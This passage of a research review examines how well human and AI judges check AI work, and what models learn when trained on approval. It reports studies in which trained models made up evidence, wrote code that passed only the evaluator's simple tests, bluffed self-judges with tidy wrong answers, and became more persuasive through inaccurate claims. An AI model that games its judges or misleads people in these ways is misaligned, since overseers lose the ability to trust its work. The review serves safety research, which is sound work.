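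Even at face value, the results are weak evidence about the effect of size, because the problems called for different kinds of mathematics and people assessed solutions they had produced or obtained themselves. Across the three surveys, the share of right answers to the profit problem hardly changed, at 50%, 47% and 48%, but the share of people who thought they were right rose from 64% to 81% and then 94%. The groups were small and their membership changed, so this could be chance. If it isn't, confidence can rise without accuracy improving even when the task stays the same size, perhaps because people come to trust the tool.

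### Attention, time and understanding

Several of these studies combine the three limits, which take some care to separate. A judge lacks attention if she misses something she had the time and knowledge to catch. She lacks time if she would have caught it with another hour, and understanding if another hour of the same kind of reading wouldn't have helped.

*First Come First Served* offers the best evidence on attention. It gave 106 people the same five-file change with the same two defects, and swapped the positions of the two defective files. One defect was equally easy to find in either position, but the odds of finding the other were 64% lower when its file came last instead of first. If half of the reviewers found that defect in the first file, about 26% would find it in the last. The code and the defect were the same, so lack of knowledge can't explain the difference. Reviewers seem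 to have read the later files less carefully.

In *Plausibility as Failure*, raters relied more on surface cues as the tasks got denser. This also looks like a shortage of attention, but the rating form changed along with the tasks in each round, so either change could have caused the shift.

The evidence on time is thinner. Time clearly matters for the questions that Michael and colleagues asked about science-fiction stories, but they selected those questions for that reason, using an extreme limit of 45 seconds. In real software projects, according to a study described in *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021), files that later turned out to be defective had gone through review faster and with fewer people taking part. This may mean that hasty reviews let defects through, or that teams hurry over certain kinds of file which also tend to break. (Wen and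 colleagues, whose training experiments come in the next section, also put their judges under time pressure.)

Saving time doesn't necessarily improve accuracy, either. In their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave 12 people a new interface that showed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. People found errors faster, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident than people using the old interface that the agent was right. With so few participants, these effect sizes are rough.

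Understanding matters when an error isn't in any one place. Baum and colleagues measured their reviewers' working memory, the ability to keep several things in mind at once. It was moderately associated with finding defects visible only by comparing separate parts of the code, and hardly associated with finding other defects. Wang and Huang's count of pairs concerns errors that require such comparisons. More time may not help much with these if the reviewer can't hold both parts in mind, but notes or a diagram might.

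*VADE* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) provides a clearer case, though with an AI checker. The VADE system writes finance and law tasks from public documents, with a model answer to each. To produce these answers, it had a second AI worker derive the conclusions from the same evidence without seeing the first worker's analysis, then compared the two. Chen and colleagues took 133 defects that this comparison had exposed and tested whether an AI inspector would find them by reading the analysis alongside the evidence. The inspector had the same budget as the worker it replaced, and a second inspector reviewed its report.

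Together they found 57% of the defects, partly identified another 11% and missed 32%. They caught most numerical errors and missing evidence. They did worst when the analysis was consistent but the evidence also supported another reasonable answer, missing 16 of 28 such defects. Each step was sound, so someone who followed the analysis step by step had nothing to object to. A worker who hadn't seen the analysis could reach the other answer on its own.

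The comparison isn't quite fair to the inspectors, because it counts only the 133 defects that the other method found. There may be others that only an inspector would notice. Even so, the inspectors had plenty of time and access to evidence, so a lack of either doesn't explain these misses. The missed defects weren't trivial, since repairing 29 of the 42 meant changing the main conclusion.

### Longer tasks that are no harder

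The same paper contains the best evidence against treating length as the problem. Each finance task comes with a list of items that an answer has to get right, and an answer passes only if it satisfies all of them. One would expect longer lists to be much harder. Chen and colleagues report how often six AI models passed:

| Items in the list | Share of answers that passed |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 48.8% |
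| 5–6 | 40.3% |
| 7–8 | 40.2% |
| 9–11 | 33.4% |
| 12–15 | 39.5% |
| 16–20 | 32.9% |
| 21 or more | 33.0% |

Models passed 40% of tasks with six items and 33% of tasks with 21. If every item were a separate chance to fail, they would have passed only about 4% of the larger tasks. Most failures must therefore come from a few judgments, such as which time period or which definition of retention applies, and the remaining items follow fairly easily once the model gets those right.

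Chen and colleagues also tried to make tasks harder by adding layers of reasoning, each using the result of the one before. The model reached the right main conclusion in all 12 attempts at six such tasks. They conclude that adding material makes a task harder only if it changes a verifiable relationship in the answer, and that more documents or background do not make it harder.

This observation is about AI systems that do the work, and judges are in a somewhat different position. The model took 297 seconds instead of 188 on one of the extended tasks, with no loss of accuracy, because nothing stopped it from taking longer. A judge with a fixed hour can't always take extra time. She also may not know which parts of a padded report are background until she has read them, whereas its author knows where the substance is.

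But the finding does count against a crude version of the divergence claim, in which each extra page makes approval less reliable. In *Managing Verification Debt*, a commentary on using AI in research, Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) similarly argue that checking time can't be inferred from an output's length. A long summary of familiar material, for instance, may be easy to assess. The divergence argument works only if the extra length contains more things that could make the conclusion wrong, and the judge can't tell which of them matter.

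### Stronger experts and longer tasks

Judges lose accuracy as the expert becomes more capable, and the evidence for this is better than the evidence on task size. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) treated oversight as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger system. They rated AI models on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player 400 points ahead should win about ten games in eleven. They then measured how well models of different strengths played each side of four games.

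They used the resulting curves to calculate how often oversight would succeed if the system were 400 points stronger than the overseer. They allowed for intermediate steps, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. The calculated success rates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia (a party game about identifying liars), 10.0% for finding a hidden flaw in a computer program and 9.4% for a war game. All four rates fall further as the overseen system gets stronger.

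The rules of each game stayed the same while the players changed, so the decline comes from the difference in ability. These figures therefore don't show that longer work is harder to check. The task also matters a great deal, since at the same gap in ability, oversight succeeded five times as often in debate as in the search for a hidden flaw. When a flaw is hidden in a program, size and the gap in ability may each worsen the effect of the other, because a clever author has more places to put it in a long one.

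Task size is becoming a practical question. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimates a system's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR puts an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warns that its present set of tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. The figure isn't a measure of how long the tasks people delegate to the system are, or of how long checking takes. If checking took a tenth as long as doing the work, checking one 16-hour task would take over an hour and a half, far longer than the participants in most of these studies spent.

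### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies varied how much people had to check while keeping the difficulty constant. The experiment on whole papers and single pages comes closest, but its judges were AI models. Baum and colleagues used human judges and code changes of different sizes, but the code itself also differed from one change to the next.

To test how length affects checking accuracy, researchers could write a few hundred short steps of about equal difficulty, such as lines of a household budget with a reason for each, and assemble them at random into pieces of 5, 20 and 80 steps. Half of the pieces would contain one error that spoils the total, and half would contain none. The error would be of the same kind at every length and placed at a random position. Judges would approve or reject each piece, and the researchers would record how often the judges accept flawed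 work and how often they reject sound work. Both figures are needed because a judge who becomes suspicious of anything long will catch more errors without getting better at telling flawed work from sound work.

An experiment could also vary the judges' circumstances to tell the three limits apart. Some judges would get ten minutes regardless of the work's length, and others would get time in proportion to it. If time is the limit, the second group should do as well on 80 steps as on five. If they still miss more errors towards the end, attention is the more likely explanation. Another version would put the error in the relationship between two distant steps and give some judges a diagram of how the steps depend on one another. If the diagram helped, that would suggest that judges without it couldn't keep the whole in view.

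This would test how well people check, but the divergence claim is also about persuasion. To test that, the researchers would need several versions of each piece that differ in polish as well as correctness, and would have the judges pick their favorite. If the claim is right, polish will affect their choices more, and correctness less, as the number of steps increases.

Cost probably explains why nobody in these studies did this. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 40% in the share of errors caught, the researchers would need about 97 verdicts on flawed work at each length. If each step takes a minute to check, the verdicts on the 80-step pieces alone would take about 130 hours of careful reading. Paying for that time would still cost little compared with training a large model, and many of the developers who rely on human verdicts could afford it.

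## Experiments that train models on human approval

In nearly all the studies so far, people or models judged work that already existed. To test the incentive claim, researchers have to train a model on people's verdicts and compare its work before and after.

### Summaries and short instructions

Two projects at OpenAI supply the main evidence that the method works on small tasks. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues used RLHF to train models to summarise Reddit posts. People preferred these summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time. When the summaries came from a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries, people preferred them to the human-written ones 43% of the time.

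Most of the posts take a minute or two to read, and the paid judges agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other, so the judges could probably recognise a good summary. They also tended to prefer longer summaries, but length explained only part of their preference.

Stiennon and colleagues then let some models move further from the original model to get higher scores from the reward model. A little of this training improved the summaries. With more of it, the scores kept rising while people liked the summaries less, and eventually higher scores went with worse summaries. This is an example of Goodhart's law, but it isn't the failure that the divergence claim predicts, because people could still recognize a bad summary. The error was in the reward model, and a developer could discover it by showing people a few summaries.

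In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied the method to requests that customers sent to OpenAI's models. People preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When an answer was supposed to draw only on a text in the request, the trained models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

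Both projects trained models to produce output that people liked, then measured success mostly by asking people which output they liked. The results therefore support the small-task claim only if those people could tell good work from bad. That is a fair assumption for a one-paragraph summary, because a reader can compare it with the post. The assumption is less safe for harder work, and the developers couldn't tell from their own measurements if it were false.

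### Training on hurried verdicts

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of the incentive claim. It used tasks with a ground truth and distinguished three rewards: whether the answer is correct, whether a person thinks it is correct, and the automatic score that stands in for the person during training. The overtrained Reddit summaries got high automatic scores but did not fool people. Wen and colleagues tested whether a model could learn to fool people as well, even though it never interacts with them during training.

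One task used questions about long texts from QuALITY, each cut down to two options: the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to pick an option and argue for it. The other task used APPS, a collection of programming problems with an average of 34 hidden tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

For QuALITY, the researchers tried two reward models, one fitted to the human verdicts that Khan and colleagues had collected in their QuALITY experiments, and the other to about 38,700 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors say which of two AI systems gave the better answer. For APPS, they had too few human verdicts to fit a reward model, so they watched how people checked programs. People wrote 2.4 simple tests on average, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This score had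 a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, close to the 0.63 between different people's verdicts and higher than the 0.49 between people's verdicts and actual correctness.

The researchers then trained two models with about seven billion parameters each and hired people to evaluate 250 problems per task, before and after training. For QuALITY they used 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had three minutes and could consult the text, which would typically take around 15 minutes to read in full. For APPS they used ten students with Python experience, who had ten minutes and could run their own tests. They had started with more people in both groups but dismissed those who were careless or often wrong, including some who agreed with whatever the model wrote.

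The evaluators had good reason to try. On QuALITY, a correct verdict earned $3 and a wrong one $1.50. On APPS, a correct verdict earned $9 if the evaluator claimed to be certain and $4 at 75% confidence, while a wrong one earned $1 or $2. Admitting to being unsure paid $2. (At even odds, claiming certainty would have earned $5 on average, so the confidence the evaluators reported means little. Wen and colleagues advise caution with it too.)

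Training made people more likely to approve of the models' work, but the models hardly became more accurate.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, verdicts from earlier experiments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| QuALITY, Chatbot Arena comparisons | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
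| APPS, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares wrong answers to the same questions. False positives rose by 24.1 points in the first row and 18.3 in the last. After the first kind of training, the evaluators did worse than chance.

The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the set-up, so a few gullible people can't account for the increase. The evaluators didn't try less hard, either. On QuALITY they used the full three minutes in both cases, and on APPS they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

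### How the trained models won approval

On QuALITY, both the original and the trained model invented evidence, but people found the trained model's inventions more convincing. In one case, the trained model defended a wrong answer about open-access journals with made-up economic figures, and the evaluator cited those figures as a reason for agreeing. The trained model also picked real passages that seemed to support a wrong answer. Its fallacies were subtler and its arguments more consistent, whereas the original model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other.

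On APPS, wrong programs by the original model typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while those by the trained model often passed all three to five of the evaluator's tests. For one problem, the trained model's program passed fewer of the hidden tests than the original's (26.8% versus 58.3%), but only the original's program failed the evaluator's tests. The trained model also wrote programs that were harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied more on tests. It made fewer of the mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

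Some of these changes are improvements by ordinary standards. A program that doesn't read past the end of a list is better than one that does, and so is an argument that doesn't contradict itself. Wen and colleagues scored each answer as right or wrong, which gives no credit for removing one error out of three. But the errors the judge can see disappear first, so she loses evidence that the answer has others.

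The APPS result resembles the audit model, except that the judge's choice of checks is predictable because people tend to start with simple tests. Training rewarded the model only for passing the two easiest of about 34 tests.

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness. These models became more accurate, which shows that the training procedure worked. People's approval rose only slightly or fell, and false positives rose much less than in the models trained on approval. On QuALITY, the training did not reward the model for explaining its answers well, and its unconvincing explanations often left people unsure. An expert rewarded only for being right may therefore win less approval than one rewarded for approval, even when its answers are better.

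They also tried to detect the problem with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. An earlier probe had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when it saw a trigger. A similar probe did little better than chance on the model that had learned from approval. The probe may have been too weak, but the result would also make sense if this model had no internal sign of deceiving anyone and had only learned to produce the kinds of programs that earned rewards.

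### What the model and the reward model could see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll cast doubt on the QuALITY half of these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They re-ran the code and reproduced the basic pattern, in which the reward rose and accuracy didn't. But their trained models chose the same letter, either A or B, for about 98% of the questions.

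Chandna and colleagues found two causes in the code. The reward model was given only the question, the options and the argument, not the story, so it couldn't check claims about the plot. The model in training was given only the beginning of each story, about a tenth of an average one. They had GPT-4o rate whether these fragments contained enough information to answer the questions, and it rated them insufficient 86% to 88% of the time. When a model can't find the right answer and the reward model can't recognise it, training can teach the model little except how to sound convincing.

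They then gave both models the full story, which required a newer model that could take in longer texts. They also asked it to reason before answering and told the reward model to distrust quotes that didn't match the story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. (The training curve in a longer version of the post starts at 36% and ends at 70%.) When they withheld the story again but kept the other changes, the model learned little and its accuracy stayed close to chance.

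That last comparison, which changes only whether the story is in view, is the most informative result in the dispute. Training on the reward mostly taught the model to be right when the story was in view, but taught it almost nothing about the questions when the story was not.

Chandna and colleagues go too far when their summary attributes the reward hacking entirely to the missing text, because they also report that the hacking had already disappeared in the version that withheld the text but used the newer model and prompts. They define hacking as a rising reward with falling accuracy. This definition doesn't cover a model that becomes more convincing while its accuracy stays flat, which is close to what Wen and colleagues originally reported.

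The control experiment's result is also hard to explain if the model had no useful information. The model rewarded for correctness improved, and it may have seen the same fragments. If so, it may have learned to guess from the wording of the options, or the fragments may have been more useful than GPT-4o rated them.

Wen and colleagues replied, in the forum version of the criticism, that they had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate human judges who don't have time to check a long article. They said they had neither told the model they were training to deceive anyone nor rewarded deception itself. They added that popular training software commonly shortens inputs, and that companies with less computing power than the largest developers may well have the same problem.

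The critics object that the original paper never mentioned these choices, but an appendix lists the reward model's inputs, and the story isn't among them. However, the list also omits the story for the model in training, which did see part of it, so few readers would have realized that the reward model saw none of it.

The reply is a reasonable defence of the reward model, because a judge may be unable to consult the evidence, and the theory of Lang and colleagues addresses exactly that case. It is a weaker defence of the model in training, because the argument is about experts who know more than the judge. A model that has read a tenth of the story knows less than the evaluators, who had three minutes to look through all of it. The experiment shows that a poorly informed model can learn to bluff and that its bluffs work on people in a hurry, but not that a knowledgeable one would bluff when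 the truth was available and also earned approval.

The programming result has held up better. About a third of the problem descriptions were too long and got cut off, and the limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect, but they didn't re-run the experiment. The retrained QuALITY model was still wrong 28% of the time, and because they didn't repeat any of the human evaluations either, it isn't known whether people found its wrong answers harder to reject than before.

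Nobody in this dispute denies that training on approval can reward a model for misleading people. Chandna and colleagues say the incentive clearly exists in theory and has already caused trouble in products trained on their users' reactions. (A later section describes the best-known case, an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew.) But they question how strong the effect is when paid annotators judge the answers and the developer hasn't hidden the evidence from the reward model.

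### What people reward apart from being right

How strong the effect is depends partly on what annotators like, and three studies from 2023 looked at this directly.

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, by Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, compared people's overall ratings of AI-written text with the specific errors in it. Factual mistakes lowered the ratings too little. People also noticed fewer of these mistakes when the text was more assertive, and the paper found preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models more assertive.

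In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues examined existing comparison data and found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. They also asked people to choose between a truthful correction of a misconception and a well-written answer that agreed with it. Most chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognise. This gives some support to the limits claim, at least as it applies to the judge's understanding. However, Wen and colleagues point out that the model in these tests with people was instructed to deceive them, so those tests show what can fool a judge without showing what a model learns.

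Length is the easiest bias to measure. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues found in *A Long Way to Go* that much of the improvement in reward during RLHF came from longer answers. When they rewarded length alone, they reproduced most of the gains credited to RLHF. When they used a reward model based on votes from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, the answers grew longer and worse.

Biases like these make up the persuasiveness term in the earlier model of picking the best-liked answer. They also affect judgments of short answers, which counts somewhat against the small-task claim. None of the three studies measured whether these biases influence verdicts more as tasks get larger. The result on misconceptions comes closest, but it concerns difficulty rather than size.

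### Selecting for persuasion

More recent work found that people also reward answers for the number of facts they appear to contain. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments on political persuasion with 76,977 people in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with a policy before and after talking with an AI system that tried to change their minds about it. The researchers then had a model with web search check the accuracy of 466,769 of the systems' claims. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

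In some conditions, the researchers selected replies explicitly for persuasiveness. They fitted a reward model to 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the AI system wrote 12 or 20 possible replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted shift. The researchers did not train the AI system itself on this reward, so the procedure is close to the earlier model of picking the best-liked of many answers, and it optimizes less strongly than full RLHF.

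With two open models from Meta, selection raised the average shift in opinion by 2.3 points, from a baseline of 7.3 points, while the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 points. On the leading commercial models of the time, selection added only 0.6 points, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter much. In a separate condition, Hackenburg and colleagues trained the open models to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations. This raised their accuracy by 4.9 points but did not make them more persuasive.

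A loss of 2.2 points is small, but in the earlier model, picking the best-liked answer always raised quality at least a little, because quality and appeal were independent. The loss suggests that they weren't independent here. The replies the reward model favoured must have been less accurate than average.

The explanation seems to be that selection led the open models to make more checkable claims, about one more per conversation. Across the experiments, the conditions with more claims were generally more persuasive. When the models made more claims, a smaller share of them also tended to be accurate. When told to rely on facts and evidence, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the share that was accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

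The false claims themselves don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it didn't become significantly more persuasive. For a given total number of claims, conditions with more false ones weren't more persuasive either. The inaccuracy looks like a side effect of producing as many claims as possible.

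The larger number of claims also makes the loss of quality harder to assess. In the conditions estimated to be the most persuasive, the systems made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0% across all conditions. They therefore gave people about 6.6 inaccurate claims instead of 0.9, but also about 15.5 accurate ones instead of 4.7. Which kind of conversation is better may depend on whether someone wants to learn as many facts as possible or to rely on what she hears.

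Larger changes came from the developers' own training. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI hasn't published how the training differed, so the comparison is only weak evidence that rewarding approval was responsible.

These experiments test the incentive claim unusually directly because they rewarded only persuasion. By contrast, a developer who asks annotators which answer is better at least invites them to consider accuracy. There is no correct opinion on most of the policies, so the accuracy of the supporting claims is the only measure of quality.

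### Against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) later compared AI systems with professional persuaders and competitive debaters in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They collected 18,978 conversations about British policies and charitable giving. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters helped choose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

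The debaters shifted people's agreement by 8.3 points, and the AI systems shifted it by 4.6 points more. In the next round, 43 of the debaters returned after two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which showed them how each conversation had gone and what the AI would have written. They still trailed the AI systems by 4.1 points. In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7p more than a control group, and those who had talked to an AI system gave 21p more.

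When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on their opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading matters less for training than for politics, because a judge usually gives her verdict right after reading the work.

Nobody had trained these systems on the participants' reactions. The researchers only told them to use facts and evidence, a strategy that had worked well in 2025. The experiments show how persuasive current models can be on request, but they don't test whether rewarding approval makes models persuasive. They suggest that current models have the skill to exploit a reward for persuasion, which GPT-4 seemed to lack in 2023.

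Participants were also very poor at noticing inaccuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with a feeling of having learned a lot. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the total number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. A training reward based on reactions like these would contain hardly any information about which claims were true.

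Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether the AI systems had an advantage because they wrote more. They limited some of the systems to the length and pace of debaters, about 50 words per message with a wait of about a minute and a half before each. Normally the systems wrote almost 300 words in under a second. The limited systems made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and were only as persuasive as the coached debaters.

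This experiment comes closer than the others in this section to changing the amount of work while keeping the expert the same, and people were more willing to agree when there was more work. It doesn't show whether volume itself persuades people or whether they run out of time to object, because the slower systems also gave them longer to think. In a conversation of typical length, 14 minutes, 37 claims leave about 23 seconds for each, including the time to write a reply.

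## Experiments that train models against weaker AI judges

Wen and colleagues could afford human verdicts on only 250 problems per task, and only before and after training. Researchers who use an AI model as the judge can collect verdicts throughout training. One study below gathered more than 400,000 verdicts over 42 training runs, using about 67 hours of computing on a single graphics processor. In most of these studies, the researchers use problems with known answers, hide the answers from the judge, and compare its verdicts with the truth as training goes on. They can also train for as long as they like, or change only the strength of the judge.

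The drawback of using AI judges is that they may fail in ways that people don't. The judge is also often at least as strong as the model it judges. In several of these studies, it is much larger than that model and is weak only compared with the answer key.

### How far training can go before it backfires

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. Then they optimised a language model against a small reward model and scored its answers with the large one.

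The true score rose at first and then fell, while the small reward model's score kept rising. Gao and his co-authors measured how far the language model had moved from its starting point by a distance *d*, the square root of the KL divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ). When they picked the best-scoring of many answers, the true score followed the curve

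*d*(α − β*d*),

where α is the initial rate of improvement and β determines how quickly the improvement wears off. For illustration, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, the true score peaks at 1.25 when *d* is 2.5, which takes about 1,400 candidate answers. At a distance of 5, the gain is gone. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with the logarithm of *d* inside the brackets.

The earlier model of picking the best-liked answer can't produce this fall, because in that model quality always rises a little. Gao and his co-authors attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which training produces answers unlike any that the small reward model learned from, so its scores for them become unreliable. Larger reward models and more comparison data reduced the problem. A 6-billion-parameter language model exploited the reward model about as much as a 1.2-billion-parameter one, though two sizes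 are too few to establish a trend.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derived a version of the curve that accounts for how much comparison data the reward model was trained on, and tested it with a 70-billion-parameter model in place of the human judges.

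These experiments measure how badly a reward model copies a judge. They can't reveal the judge's own mistakes, because they treat whatever the large model prefers as correct. Gao and his co-authors acknowledge this, and give the example of labellers who choose answers that only appear to match what they want. To measure that kind of error, researchers need a ground truth that doesn't come from any judge.

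### Learning first, bluffing later

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model from Alibaba, using GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems with known answers. They rewarded the model according to how likely a judge was to answer "Yes" to "Is the answer correct?" The judge was the current version of the model being trained.

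Accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%, almost exactly as it did for a model trained with the answer key. This is good evidence for the small-task claim. But when Rentschler and Roberts kept training, accuracy collapsed while the reward continued to rise. The solutions became formulaic. Some declared that the answer was the only logical conclusion, and others repeated it over and over. Averaging the verdicts of four different judges made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse.

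Showing the judge the right answer for a random 10% of the problems did prevent it, and even 1% prevented most of the damage. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the known answers anchor the judge's idea of correctness. The form of the reward may also have helped, because it was the logarithm of the judge's probability of "Yes", which heavily penalizes a confident rejection. Suppose that bluffing raises this probability from 95% to 99% when the judge hasn't been shown the answer, and that a wrong answer gets 0.1% when it has. If the judge is shown answers for 1% of the problems, bluffing gains an average of about 0.04 per problem from the higher probabilities and loses about 0.07 from the rejections. If so, the known answers worked like the rare audits with large penalties described earlier.

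### More convincing, no more correct

In other experiments, approval rose without the initial period of learning. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, also had a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters judge its own answers to GSM8K problems. The model wrote four answers to each question, and Zhou then trained it to prefer the ones it had accepted over the ones it had rejected. Its accuracy started low because Zhou made it answer in a terse format that prevented long reasoning.

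When Zhou rewarded the model for the judge's approval, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, acceptance hardly changed, so the rise came from rewarding approval and not from training in general. The new wrong answers were shorter on average than the old ones and looked tidy, but their arithmetic was wrong.

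They also fooled judges that weren't used in training. The share of wrong answers accepted rose from 48% to 57% for a Llama model from Meta, and from 76% to 92% for a Gemma model from Google. When training instead required Qwen, Llama and Gemma all to accept an answer, the share of wrong answers that passed all three rose from 41% to 73%.

The effect also occurs without training. Zhou had a small model write 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems and kept one that the judge accepted, if any. The judge's acceptance rate exceeded the share of programs that passed hidden tests by 20 percentage points with one program per problem and by 59 points with 16 to choose from. The share that passed rose only from 27% to 29%. This resembles the bottom rows of the earlier table on picking the best of 100, where selection is almost entirely for persuasiveness.

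The judge could have done much better, since it solved 93% of the GSM8K problems when working alone. When Zhou told it to recompute the answer before deciding, it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before making any comparison, it accepted only 1.2%, even though the proposed answer was visible throughout. This may explain why Cai and colleagues had little success telling judges to solve a question first. A judge that has seen an answer can appear to work through the problem while only reproducing the answer it was shown.

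Having the judge commit to its own answer first helps only if the judge can do the task. On the programming problems, this helped a judge with 8 billion parameters but made one with 1.7 billion slightly worse, because most of the smaller judge's own programs were wrong. A non-expert judge would often have the same problem. Zhou's set-up also reverses the situation in the argument, because the handicap was given to the model in training instead of the judge.

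### Small models against several judges

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking* (Wang, 2026) used judges that were separate from the models in training, and varied both. The models in training were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. After some training on worked solutions, they solved 33% and 61% of 200 GSM8K problems set aside for testing. The judge saw each problem and solution and had to answer "Yes" or "No" without reasoning first. The reward was its confidence in "Yes".

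The table shows the results for three Qwen judges and for a control in which the reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Model in training | Source of the reward | Accuracy, before and after 150 steps | Share of answers the judge accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | Judge with 1.5 billion parameters | 33%, 9% | 68%, 100% |
| 0.5 billion | Judge with 3 billion | 33%, 25% | 57%, 91% |
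| 0.5 billion | Judge with 7 billion | 33%, 33% | 47%, 58% |
| 0.5 billion | Answer key | 33%, 32% | – |
| 1.5 billion | Judge with 1.5 billion | 61%, 43% | 78%, 99% |
| 1.5 billion | Judge with 3 billion | 61%, 59% | 69%, 90% |
| 1.5 billion | Judge with 7 billion | 61%, 61% | 66%, 78% |
| 1.5 billion | Answer key | 61%, 65% | – |

Across all 12 combinations of model and judge, average accuracy never rose more than 4 points above its starting level. On a larger test of 500 problems, the answer key raised the bigger model's accuracy by 5.4 points (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 9.6). The smaller model gained 2.2 points, which could be chance.

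The smaller model's lack of improvement can't be blamed on the judge, because correct rewards didn't clearly improve it either. But the model finished at 32% when trained with the answer key and at 9% with the weakest Qwen judge, so rewarding approval does seem to have done harm where scores fell steeply.

The strongest Qwen judge gave a score of 0.82 out of 1 to a wrong solution by the larger model, and so accepted it. The task was to find the total number of pictures drawn when Randy drew 5, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The model correctly worked out that Peter drew 8 and Quincy drew 28, but then added 5 + 8 + 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

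An AI agent sorted 220 accepted answers of this kind by their first mistake. In 127, the method was wrong, for instance because a step was missing. Another 54 contained an arithmetic slip, and 28 misread a number or a relationship in the problem. A few turned out to be right or debatable. The wrong answers were ordinary wrong solutions, without strange strings of text that happen to fool a judge.

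The studies' control experiments suggest why Rentschler and Roberts saw accuracy climb above 90% when Zhou and Wang saw no such improvement. Training with the answer key also took Rentschler and Roberts's model above 90%, but it added only about 3 points in Zhou's experiment and at most about 5 in Wang's. In those two experiments, the model could improve its accuracy only a little, at least in a short training run, and becoming more persuasive was easier. The same pattern appeared in the QuALITY dispute, where the model learned to be right when it could see the story but learned little when it couldn't.

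If this is correct, rewarding a model for approval can teach it to answer correctly when it can find the right answers, but tends to teach it to bluff when it can't or when it has little left to learn. Developers who test their method on tasks the model can master would then see the gains in accuracy but not the bluffing. But the studies also differ in their models, judges and training methods, so the comparison is only suggestive.

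### Whether the judge or the gap sets the pace

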